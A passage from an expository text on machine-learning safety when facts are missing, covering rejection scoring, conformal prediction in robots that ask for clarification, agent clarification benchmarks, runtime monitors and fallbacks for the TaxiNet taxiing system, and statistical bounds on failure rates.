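Their method divides the input space (all possible combinations of the recorded values) into boxes and gives each box a score for how well the training data cover it:

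1. Start with one box that spans the range of every feature in the training data. Imagine it evenly filled with artificial points, as many as there are training cases.
2. Cut the box in two at the value of one feature that best separates training cases from artificial points. The method prefers to cut important features and long sides.
3. Treat each new box the same way, again with equal numbers of training cases and artificial points.
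4. Stop when several cuts in a row separate almost nothing, which suggests that the training cases are spread evenly within the box.
5. Score each box, and reject any prediction for a case in a box whose score is below a chosen threshold.

For example, suppose a box contains 100 training cases and 100 artificial points, and the lowest fifth of one sensor's range holds 90 of the training cases and 20 of the artificial points. A cut at the top of that fifth separates them from the other 10 training cases and 80 artificial points. The Gini index, which measures how mixed a group is, falls from 0.5 to an average of 0.25. The number of artificial points on each side of a cut is proportional to the length of that side, so the computer can calculate it without generating the points. Otherwise, the number of points needed to fill the space would grow exponentially with the number of features.

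The score of a box $R$ with $n$ training cases is

$$S(R) = \sum_i f_i \,\frac{n}{n + \ell_i N/d},$$

where $f_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, $\ell_i$ is the share of that feature's range that the box spans, $N$ is the total number of training cases and $d$ is the number of features. With 1,000 training cases and two equally important features, a box with 300 cases that spans a fifth of each range scores 300/(300 + 100) = 0.75. A box with 5 cases that spans half of each range scores 5/(5 + 250), or about 0.02.

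When the model predicts a number, the system uses this score alone to decide whether to reject the prediction. When the model predicts a class, the system accepts the prediction only if both the box's score and the model's confidence are high enough. It checks confidence too because a dense box might be hard to classify if it lies on a class boundary, while a sparse one might be easy if it is far from any boundary.

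### How much the rejected predictions differed

Gu and Easwaran tried the method on four datasets. Two required predicting a number. One used 22 measurements to predict the silica content of iron ore in a processing plant, and the other used 21 to predict the torque needed to move a robot arm. In both, rejecting the predictions with very low scores reduced the average and the largest errors.

The other two datasets were for classification. One had 24 sensor readings from the wall-following robot and four possible movements, and the other had 30 measurements of breast tissue that was either benign or malignant. The results varied a lot with the model and the threshold, as shown by this selection of predictions that had already passed the confidence threshold.

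| Task and model | Minimum confidence | Minimum score | Share rejected for low score | Accuracy of accepted | Accuracy of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, neural network | 0.80 | 0.2 | 25% | 91.6% | 82.1% |
| Robot movement, neural network | 0.95 | 0.6 | 46% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Robot movement, support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.3 | 14% | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| Breast tissue, support vector machine | 0.80 | 0.6 | 73% | 98.5% | 98.9% |

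The breast tissue network gives the best evidence for the method. Its average confidence in the rejected predictions was 98%, but only 82% of them were right. Out of 1,000 confident diagnoses, the method would reject 250, of which about 45 would be wrong and 205 right. By Chow's rule, rejecting them is worthwhile if passing a case to a doctor is less than about 18% as bad as a wrong diagnosis.

For the robot's movements, the score added little. The system rejected nearly half of the network's confident predictions, and the rejected ones were almost as accurate as those it accepted. In the last row, the rejected predictions were slightly more accurate than the accepted ones.

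The test cases were random samples from the same datasets as the training cases, so these experiments don't show how well the method would work in a new environment. Gu and Easwaran also didn't run a backup controller, so they only assume that rejecting a prediction helps. They acknowledge that the score is a rule of thumb, that it works better on tables with few columns than on images, and that they have no principled way to set the threshold.

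Like the novelty detection discussed earlier, the method can't detect a missing column, so it would not reject an object drifting towards the lane. The score weights each feature by its importance, so even an unusual value in a recorded column may have little effect if the column seemed unimportant in training.

### A robot that asks which bowl

Sometimes a person nearby knows the missing fact. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. No camera can show which bowl the person meant, and the metal one could start a fire.

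*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called KnowNo for such cases. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, receives the instruction and a written list of the objects in view. It proposes four next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then rates how likely each of the five is to be right, and the ratings add up to one.

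These ratings are often overconfident, so the method doesn't take them at face value. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, if new cases resemble the calibration cases. It works as follows:

1. Collect $N$ calibration cases in which someone has marked the right action.
2. For each case, compute a score of 1 minus the model's rating of the right action. A high score means that the model gave the right action a low rating.
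3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$, sort the scores, and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $\hat q$.
4. In a new case, keep every option that the model rates at $1-\hat q$ or more.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person.

With 19 calibration scores and a 10% error target, the method takes the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.7, the method keeps every option rated at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Two bowls rated 0.45 and 0.40 both stay, so the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the ratings had been 0.90 and 0.05, only one bowl would have stayed and the robot would have acted.

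The 90% comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, and whenever it is, the right action stays in the set. The 90% does not depend on how good the language model is. A poor model gives low ratings to many right actions, which lowers the rating an option needs to stay in the set, so the robot asks more often.

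In a task with several steps, the robot's first action affects the situations it meets later, so the steps are not independent cases. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case and score it by the lowest rating the model gave to any of the right actions.

### How often the robots succeeded and asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the model was told only some of them. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed often ambiguous instructions to fetch or throw away objects. The table compares KnowNo with two alternatives. "Running total" selects options, starting with the highest-rated, until their ratings add up to a chosen level. The researchers set that level so that the method's planning success in simulation matched KnowNo's.

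| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Running total | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Running total | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its target for choosing the right plan in both experiments, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can then carry it out.

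Asking questions improved planning in the kitchen by 25 percentage points, and the robot asked in 67% of trials, or about 2.7 questions for each wrong plan avoided. By Chow's reasoning, that is worthwhile if a question is less than about 37% as bad as a wrong plan. Most household failures probably meet that condition, since a question takes seconds. But many of the test instructions were deliberately ambiguous, and the balance would be different in a home where most instructions are clear.

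The choice of language model affected the number of questions much more than the success rate. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the last two options on the list, whatever they were. With this model, the planner still chose correctly in 87% of cases but had to ask a question in 86%.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over cases like the calibration cases. It doesn't mean that the robot has a 90% chance of being right about this particular bowl. Suppose that 80% of instructions are routine and the set always contains the right action for them, but that it contains the right action for only half of the other 20%. The average is then 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, but the user can't tell which kind of instruction the robot has just received.

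The average also depends on which calibration cases happen to be drawn. With only 19 cases, about one calibration set in twenty would produce a true rate below 77% (the author's calculation). With 400, the number Ren and colleagues used, about one set in twenty would produce a rate below about 87%. They also tightened the threshold until they could be 99% confident of meeting the target with the calibration set they had. Labelling 400 cases took them an hour and a half for single actions and about four hours for longer tasks.

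The problem is harder when the right action is not on the list. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", helps if the model rates it highly enough to stay in the set, because the person can then supply the missing action. But suppose both bowls are metal, and the model rates the smaller one at 0.8 and the fifth option at 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, only the smaller bowl stays in the set, and the robot puts it in the microwave. The 90% target accounts for such failures only at the rate they occurred in calibration. If the object detector misses the second bowl, the list given to the language model shows no ambiguity to ask about.

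The method also assumes that people answer correctly, which the remote agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin did not.

Unlike Chow's rule, conformal prediction doesn't account for how serious an error is. Suppose the model rates the metal bowl at 0.75 and the plastic one at 0.20. With a threshold of 0.3, only the metal bowl stays in the prediction set, so the robot doesn't ask. If the ratings were accurate probabilities and a mistake were 100 times as bad as a question, acting would have an expected loss of 25 and asking a loss of 1. A designer can lower the error target for the whole robot, but then it also asks more often about harmless choices, such as which mug to use.

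### When the cases change

The guarantee no longer holds if the cases change. In the example with two kinds of instructions, suppose the robot moves to a home where 60% of instructions are difficult. The set now contains the right action in only 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70% of cases, although neither the robot nor its threshold has changed.

The move is a distribution shift relative to the calibration data. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes three ways such shifts arise. The training data may cover some of the intended conditions poorly, as when a model has seen stop signs mainly in clear weather. Developers may have trained the model in a simulator that differs from the real world. Or rare cases may become common, as when a hospital that treats many military veterans adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital. This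 last kind of shift can cause errors even if the training data included every type of case, because learning methods tend to trade more errors on rare cases for fewer on common ones.

A machine could refuse to operate outside its operational design domain. A car meant for daytime motorways in good weather can check its position by satellite and look for fog with its cameras. But as the National Academies point out, if the car uses a learned model to detect fog, the model will sometimes miss it.

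### Why novelty detection misses some new things

New kinds of objects also turn up within the intended conditions. The network represents each input internally as a list of numbers. A novelty detector compares this list with the lists for familiar inputs and raises an alarm if it is far from them.

According to the National Academies, a detector that relies on a network's representations can miss new objects because the network learns to represent only what its training task required. A classifier, for example, represents the features that separate its classes. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network may give it almost the same representation, and the detector then does not flag it.

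Suppose a network learned to tell bowls from cups using pictures of plastic ones. It could separate them by shape alone, without needing to represent material. A metal bowl of the same shape can then have the same representation as a plastic one. A detector with a stricter threshold would raise more alarms about oddly shaped plastic bowls and still miss the metal one.

Networks that learn without labels have a similar problem, because they represent the ways their training data varied. More varied data helps, but nobody can guarantee that it varies in every way that will matter later.

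Testing a novelty detector is difficult for the same reason. Engineers can hold back some unusual objects from the training data and count how many the detector catches, but the result applies to future unfamiliar objects only if those resemble the ones held back. The National Academies conclude that engineers can't check this assumption before the system goes into use. When engineers collect examples of a new object, they usually add them to the training data, so the object is no longer new to the system.

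The National Academies recommend designing for these errors by combining caution with further sensing. A car that can't identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down to get a better look and leave a wide margin around anything unfamiliar that might move. This helps when the car fails to identify an object, but not when it confidently misidentifies one.

### Do newer robots notice an incomplete instruction?

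Later tests of KnowNo and similar methods have been less encouraging. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ in one detail. For example, one version asks for coffee in a ceramic mug and the other for coffee in a mug, when the room has both a ceramic and a glass mug. A good method should keep more options for the vague version. With GPT-4, KnowNo did so in 16% of pairs, and the best combination of method and model did so in 44%. Most methods either almost never asked or almost always did.

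This doesn't necessarily contradict the conformal guarantee, which concerns how often the set contains the right action. A robot that asks about everything can meet the target without distinguishing vague instructions from clear ones. Ivanova and colleagues also repeated KnowNo's original test with GPT-3.5 and got results similar to the original study's, with 79% success and questions in 80% of cases. They suspect KnowNo did well there because the tasks were simpler, with one step and three or four objects. The language models they tested were already old in 2025, so newer ones might do better.

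A robot that receives no usable instruction may do what was common in its training. *LangForce* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on camera images alone, without instructions. The model succeeded in 86% to nearly 100% of simulated tasks when each scene had only one possible task. When the same scene fitted several tasks, it succeeded in 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for a model that received the instruction. This kind of model has no mechanism that makes it stop when the instruction is missing.

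*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extended KnowNo to cover what the robot can do. The system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator, and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes. The model then rates the descriptions along with the option "none of the above". If one movement remains after the conformal step, the robot carries it out, and if several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to guide the arm by remote control and learns from the correction.

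The quality of the ratings mattered a great deal. The model was often overconfident when the researchers asked for its ratings directly, but when they told it to reason step by step first, it found ambiguity nearly everywhere, and some versions of the system asked a question almost every time. Having the model list what the user might have meant and then rate the movements for each meaning worked better. For the instruction "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side", the list includes the possibility that the user is left-handed. If all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, some of the probability then goes to "none of the above".

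Asking raised the success rate for ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a similar system that never asked. With 20 trials, that is three more successes, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the cup task, people had to intervene during 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in. This comparison counts a question as a single step, which seems fair for a short question but doesn't account for the interruption.

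Other recent work also treats noticing that a fact is missing as the difficult part. *CLUE* (2026) calls it an open question how a robot can detect that an instruction is ambiguous in the scene in front of it. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models without guidance overestimate how well they understand vague commands, but it has not yet tested its remedy on moving robots.

### Software agents that carry on without asking

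Similar language models also run software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer rather than in the physical world. Researchers have tested newer models in these agents than in robots. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of simulated office work, with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came about halfway through the work on average. A physical machine that waited that long could already have taken an irreversible step.

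The newest models still seldom ask for missing facts in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents on requests from simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. When agents did ask about an unsaid requirement on these tasks, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases.

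Whether an agent can recover a missing fact seems to depend on how obvious it is that the fact is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how much agents would gain if they received the information they asked for. When the goal was incomplete, success rose by about 15 percentage points. Agents had done worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, and clarification more than closed that gap. Clarification made almost no difference for constraints, the rules an agent must not break. Success was 33.6 points lower when a constraint was missing than when it was ambiguous, and clarification narrowed that gap by only 0.1 points. This may be because an agent can't start work without a goal, so the omission is obvious, while an agent that has never heard of a rule has no reason to ask about it.

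*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes simulated science tasks in which the researchers removed the rule specifying which box an object belonged in. Some agents picked a box and finished without asking for the rule.

### The cost of asking too often

A robot that asks about everything would avoid many of these failures, but few people would keep using it. In an invented example, a household robot gets 100 instructions a day, 5 of them ambiguous, and it guesses wrong on half of the ambiguous ones if it doesn't ask. Each question takes the user one minute, and each mistake takes ten minutes to fix. The user would lose 25 minutes a day if the robot never asked, 100 if it always asked, and 5 if it asked only about the ambiguous instructions. If one of the mistakes could start a fire, always asking would be better than never asking, but asking only about the ambiguous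 instructions would still be best.

People expect a helper to work out many missing facts without asking. Ivanova and colleagues count a question as correct only when the answer depends on the user's preferences, such as which mug to use, so they don't want a robot to ask whether to wash vegetables before making a salad. That standard is reasonable for salad, but they also apply it to choices that affect safety, such as which plate can go in a microwave, where a needless question does less harm than a wrong guess.

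Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. Uber's operator in Tempe paid less attention after dozens of uneventful trips, and someone who has approved 95 obvious actions may approve the next one without reading it. To reduce the number of questions, *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the robot's language model to produce smaller prediction sets under the conformal method. In its experiments, the robot needed help less often.

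A question is also useful only if its answer could change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests for this in software agents by including hidden facts that describe the situation but don't affect the best choice, like the colour of the object beside the lane. It also cites comparisons in which simulated users were more cooperative than real ones, which inflates agents' success rates. A robot that does well with a simulated user who patiently answers every question may do worse with a tired person.

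## A camera-steered aircraft: a runtime monitor and a simple fallback

A kitchen robot can usually wait for an answer, but a machine that is already moving may have to react before anyone can reply. Engineers can give such a machine a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the learned component is still reliable, and a fallback, a simpler behaviour that takes over when it isn't. Many researchers have tried this on TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for the US defence research programme Assured Autonomy to steer aircraft on the ground.

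TaxiNet's neural network receives images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the line.

### Shadows, dim light and a crossing runway

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds of each 30-second run and then stay there. It did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated failed runs using the true position instead of the network's estimate,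 the aircraft always met the requirement, so the failures came from the network's estimates rather than the steering.

Boeing had not told the testers which images it had trained the network on, so they had to infer the gaps in the training data from the network's failures. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and the painted lines disappear, the aircraft veered off completely. The network also did badly at some times on clear afternoons, although the images were bright. The testers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture in those hours, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations in the network's performance disappeared. Tyre marks on the runway, which they had also expected to matter, had a negligible effect.

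They then retrained the network on new simulated images, using as many as Boeing had.

| Version of the network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining greatly reduced runway departures, but the last retrained version did worse than the others on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues call its remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

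Retraining also helps only with conditions that somebody has thought to simulate. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) trained a similar network on images of clear mornings, then simulated 20 runs in which rain started after 20 seconds. The aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

### The Simplex arrangement

The usual way to combine a learned controller with a fallback is the Simplex architecture. It has four parts:

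- The learned controller steers in normal operation.
- The runtime monitor checks whether the aircraft is still safe.
- A simpler controller, which engineers can test or prove thoroughly, brings the aircraft to safety. On a runway it can just brake.
- The switching rule determines when the simpler controller takes over.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the monitor and fallback limit the learned controller's authority to situations where the conditions for relying on it still hold. They are not meant to make the controller verifiable.

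The monitor's main advantage when facts are missing is that it doesn't have to identify them. If it measures the aircraft's position independently, it can detect a sideways drift whether the cause is a shadow, rain or something nobody has considered. Novelty detection, by contrast, has to detect that the image is unusual.

### Recoverable states and the switching boundary

An aircraft's state here means its position, heading and speed at one moment. A state is safe if the aircraft is on the runway. It is recoverable if the fallback, taking over in that state, would keep the aircraft on the runway until it stops. An aircraft 30 cm from the edge and drifting outwards at speed is in a safe state but not a recoverable one, because the brakes can no longer keep it on the runway. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable, rather than wait until the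 aircraft leaves the runway.

Suppose a wrong estimate makes the aircraft drift sideways at 0.5 m/s. The monitor needs 2 seconds to detect that the aircraft has crossed the switching boundary, and stopping then takes 4 seconds at steady deceleration. If the aircraft keeps its heading while it brakes, its sideways speed falls steadily to zero and averages half of 0.5 m/s. The total drift is

$$0.5 \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(4) = 1 + 1 = 2\ \text{m}.$$

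The switching boundary must therefore lie at least 2 m inside the safe edge. If the safe edge is 8 m from the centreline, the fallback has to take over when the aircraft is no more than 6 m out. If the monitor's position estimate can be wrong by half a metre, the boundary has to move in to 5.5 m.

The right boundary depends on how fast the aircraft drifts. At 1 m/s, the aircraft drifts 4 m during the same delays. Engineers must either set the boundary for the fastest drift that can occur or have the monitor recalculate it from the measured drift. Flying at half the forward speed reduces the margin needed to only 0.75 m, because the aircraft then drifts at 0.25 m/s and takes 2 seconds to stop.

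Braking on a runway is an unusually easy fallback. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose camera system fails. Landing straight away might put it in a tree or on a road. They define a recovery set as a set of states in which the machine can stay safely without the failed perception system, such as standing still in a field. Their controller adjusts the normal flight so that a safe path into such a set always exists, which restricts the route even when nothing has gone wrong.

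### Normal, slow and halt

A team led by Collins Aerospace built a Simplex-style arrangement around TaxiNet. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the neural network. One adds up velocity measurements from GPS, one detects the painted line with conventional image processing, and one adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. The software uses the estimate with the highest confidence. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing.

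The software can command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. It chooses by checking where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now. Going slow shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft doesn't have to stop at every doubtful reading. An aircraft that stops unnecessarily blocks the runway for others.

To test the arrangement, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, then trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how many runs, departures or needless stops there were, so the demonstrations show that the arrangement can work but not how often it does. The engineers had also created the defect themselves and knew it would make the aircraft drift, which their monitors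 measured.

### A check that passed most of the dangerous errors

A monitor can also check the network's internal activity for signs of error. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used patterns of activity in TaxiNet's last layers that tended to accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5°. If an image produced such a pattern, the system would discard the estimate and take another picture. After a set number of such images in a row, it would abort.

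They tried this on 11,108 images from Boeing, with positions grouped into five bands across the taxiway and headings into three. The check passed 82.1% of the images. Among those, the network chose the right position band 65.8% of the time, up from 62.4% without the check, and the right heading 76% of the time, up from 70%. These gains are small, given that the check discarded nearly a fifth of the images. By the author's calculation, the network had the position right in almost half of the discarded ones.

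The published counts also include 1,027 images taken when the aircraft was in one of the two outermost bands, between 4.8 and 8 m from the centreline. The network placed the aircraft in the central band in 303 of them. These were the most dangerous errors, because they would lead the controller to make no correction. The check caught 80 of them and passed 223. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the network does best near the centreline because its training images came mainly from aircraft that were following it. A network trained this way has seen few images from far off the centreline, where correction is most needed.

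They then estimated the effect on safety by replacing the camera and network with a table of error probabilities and calculating how often the simulated aircraft would leave the taxiway. The check lowered the risk, and aborts were rare. But the calculation assumes that the mix of images stays the same as in the data set and that each error is independent of the one before. On one side of the taxiway, the network still places the aircraft in the centre for about 32% of the outermost images that pass the check. The probability of five such errors in a row would be about 0.3% if they were independent, but it could be close to 32% if one persistent shadow caused them all.

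### When the monitor lacks the same fact

Some monitors are learned models. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) used a simulator to find the positions and headings from which TaxiNet would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway. The simulations covered morning, evening and night, under clear and overcast skies. They then trained a second network to recognise the images that the camera would record at those positions and headings.

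This approach classifies errors by their consequences. Many wrong estimates are harmless because the next image corrects them, and a monitor that reacted to all of them would keep interrupting the aircraft. An earlier study by the group, *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), gives an example. In one position near the runway's edge, the monitor flagged the daytime image but not the night-time one. Both decisions were correct, because the runway lights helped TaxiNet locate the aircraft at night.

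But the second network has the same weakness as the first. It predicted failures poorly on a runway with yellow lines because its training images contained none. A monitor that learns from the same simulator as the controller can easily lack the same facts.

Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to set their monitor's alarm threshold, which gives a guarantee for a whole run. This requires calibration runs in the new conditions. That suits an airline that plans to fly an aircraft in Europe after training it on American runways, but it doesn't help with unexpected changes.

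Newer work tends to put the safety rule in a "shield", which blocks any steering command that could lead to a violation. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computed a shield for a taxiing aircraft that had to stay within 0.8 m of the centreline and 20° of its direction, and turned the rule into small decision trees that a person can read. But the trees take the aircraft's position and heading as inputs. If a camera network supplies these and places a drifting aircraft in the centre, the shield will follow the wrong branch, even though the tree itself is correct. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the network's estimates so that the shield can account for several possible positions. This makes the shield more conservative about ordinary errors, but again only as long as new images resemble the calibration images.

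Even with perfect measurements, a monitor checks only the conditions in its safety rule. If the rule covers only the distance from the centreline, the monitor classifies an aircraft heading straight for a fuel truck parked on the centreline as safe.

### Shared causes of failure

Two monitors protect better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each monitor misses 1% of the controller's dangerous errors. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss only 1 error in 10,000. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as water on a shared camera lens, both miss about 1 in 900.

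The Collins design sensibly uses three kinds of measurement, but its monitors also correct one another. Estimates made by adding up velocities or accelerations slowly accumulate error, so the software resets the GPS position using the image-processing estimate and starts the inertial estimate from the best available value. Suppose the image-processing program mistakes a line 3 m to the side for the centreline. After a reset, the GPS estimate would also be 3 m off, as would an inertial estimate started from either one. All three would then agree, but their agreement would not be evidence that they were correct. The software could catch a jump like this by comparing the size of each reset with the drift that GPS errors could plausibly have caused.

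Independent sensors remain the best response to the problem, because a shadow that confuses a camera doesn't affect a satellite signal or a gyroscope. Some limits also follow from physics and can be checked without interpreting images. At 5 m/s, the taxiing speed in Chakraborty and colleagues' simulations, an aircraft pointing 6° away from the runway's direction drifts sideways at about 0.5 m/s. A monitor can therefore keep the drift close to the figure used in the example above by comparing a gyroscope's heading with the runway's charted direction and braking whenever they differ by more than 6°. This works even if every camera fails, provided the wheels don't skid.

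### The price of false alarms

Operators will not keep using a monitor that stops the aircraft too often. Suppose it makes one check a second during a ten-minute taxi and raises a false alarm on 1 check in 1,000. If the false alarms are independent, about 45% of trips will include at least one. Requiring three alarms in a row before stopping the aircraft would almost eliminate false stops, but it would add 2 seconds to the detection time. In the earlier example, the aircraft would drift another metre in that time, so the switching boundary would have to be 3 m inside the edge instead of 2 m. Normal steering errors would then take the aircraft across the boundary more often.

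*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries. Five of them had difficulty defining the metrics for a monitor's checks. One said that passing a model's detections through a second check lowers the share of real objects that the system reports, and that a monitor has to use very little computation because cars have limited computing power. Another objected to moving all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, and argued that safety should come from the two together. That objection seems right for TaxiNet, because a network that fails in 45% of runs would force even an excellent monitor to intervene very often.

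In simulation, more than 80% of the runs in which Sinha and colleagues' monitor triggered braking would otherwise have failed, so fewer than one in five interventions was unnecessary. But *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) still describes the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. It proposes letting the learned component and the monitor share information while keeping the formal guarantees. This could reduce unnecessary interventions, but it could also let an error in one spread to the other, so the guarantees have to cover the exchange of information too.

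Layered responses make a false alarm less disruptive because the first reaction can be mild. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors of the operating conditions, of unfamiliar inputs and of odd behaviour by the model, and applies them to landing by camera. On a taxiway, rain could trigger the slow speed before the network has made any error, and the aircraft would stop only if it measurably drifted. If the rain turns out to be harmless, the aircraft loses a minute or two.

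### Machines that cannot stop

Stopping is not always safe, and neither is a manoeuvre that only seems to lead to safety, as the pullover by Cruise's robotaxi showed. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The only useful fallback in such a dive is to roll level and pull up, which must begin while there is still enough height, so the switching boundary is a moving surface above the terrain.

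Cofer's team later worked on a neural network that avoids collisions in flight. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* reports a flight demonstration of runtime assurance for such a network. The design in his earlier slides includes a baseline avoidance function that can guide the aircraft when the network's output isn't acceptable. This kind of fallback is much harder to verify than a brake because it has to keep making decisions about other traffic.

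*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes software that checks the fallback during operation, so nobody has to prove beforehand that it is safe in every situation. The software checks whether the fallback has a safe course from the state the next command would produce. If it doesn't, the software rejects the command and follows the last course that passed the check. In simulations, this prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands. The safety proof assumes that the software has an accurate model of the aircraft and the correct positions of the other aircraft, so a course that passes the check could still lead to a collision with an aircraft the sensors missed.

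## Safety standards and safety cases for what nobody has yet seen

The safety proof for the F-16s holds only if the software has the correct position of every other aircraft. Any claim that a machine is safe depends on assumptions like this, and on tests that cover a small part of the situations the machine will encounter. The claim that a car will rarely kill anyone because it has driven a million miles without killing anyone is an inductive inference. A missing fact can overturn it, just as an object drifting into the lane overturns the inference that objects beside the lane stay out of it.

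The National Academies point out that safety is a matter of degree. A system counts as safe when its risk, which combines how often and how severely it causes harm, stays below the level that society tolerates. Engineers therefore have to estimate a risk that comes partly from situations nobody has recorded.

### What a record without failures shows

Suppose a car has the same small probability $F$ of a failure on every mile. The probability of $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-F)^n$, which is close to $e^{-nF}$. The largest $F$ that still leaves a clean record a 5% chance satisfies

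$$e^{-nF} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad F = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ failure-free miles, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$ per mile. The figure of 1 in 17,000 for Uber's 50,000 runs along its route in Tempe comes from the same bound.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet caused one death, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles (this author's calculation). Measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the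 same hundred cars.

Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the equivalent requirement is about 4 million miles without an injury. Driverless Future, a commentator's website, objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which would raise the requirement for fatalities from 275 million miles to 291 million. The objection is correct, since a crash that kills two people is one failure, but it makes little difference to the result.

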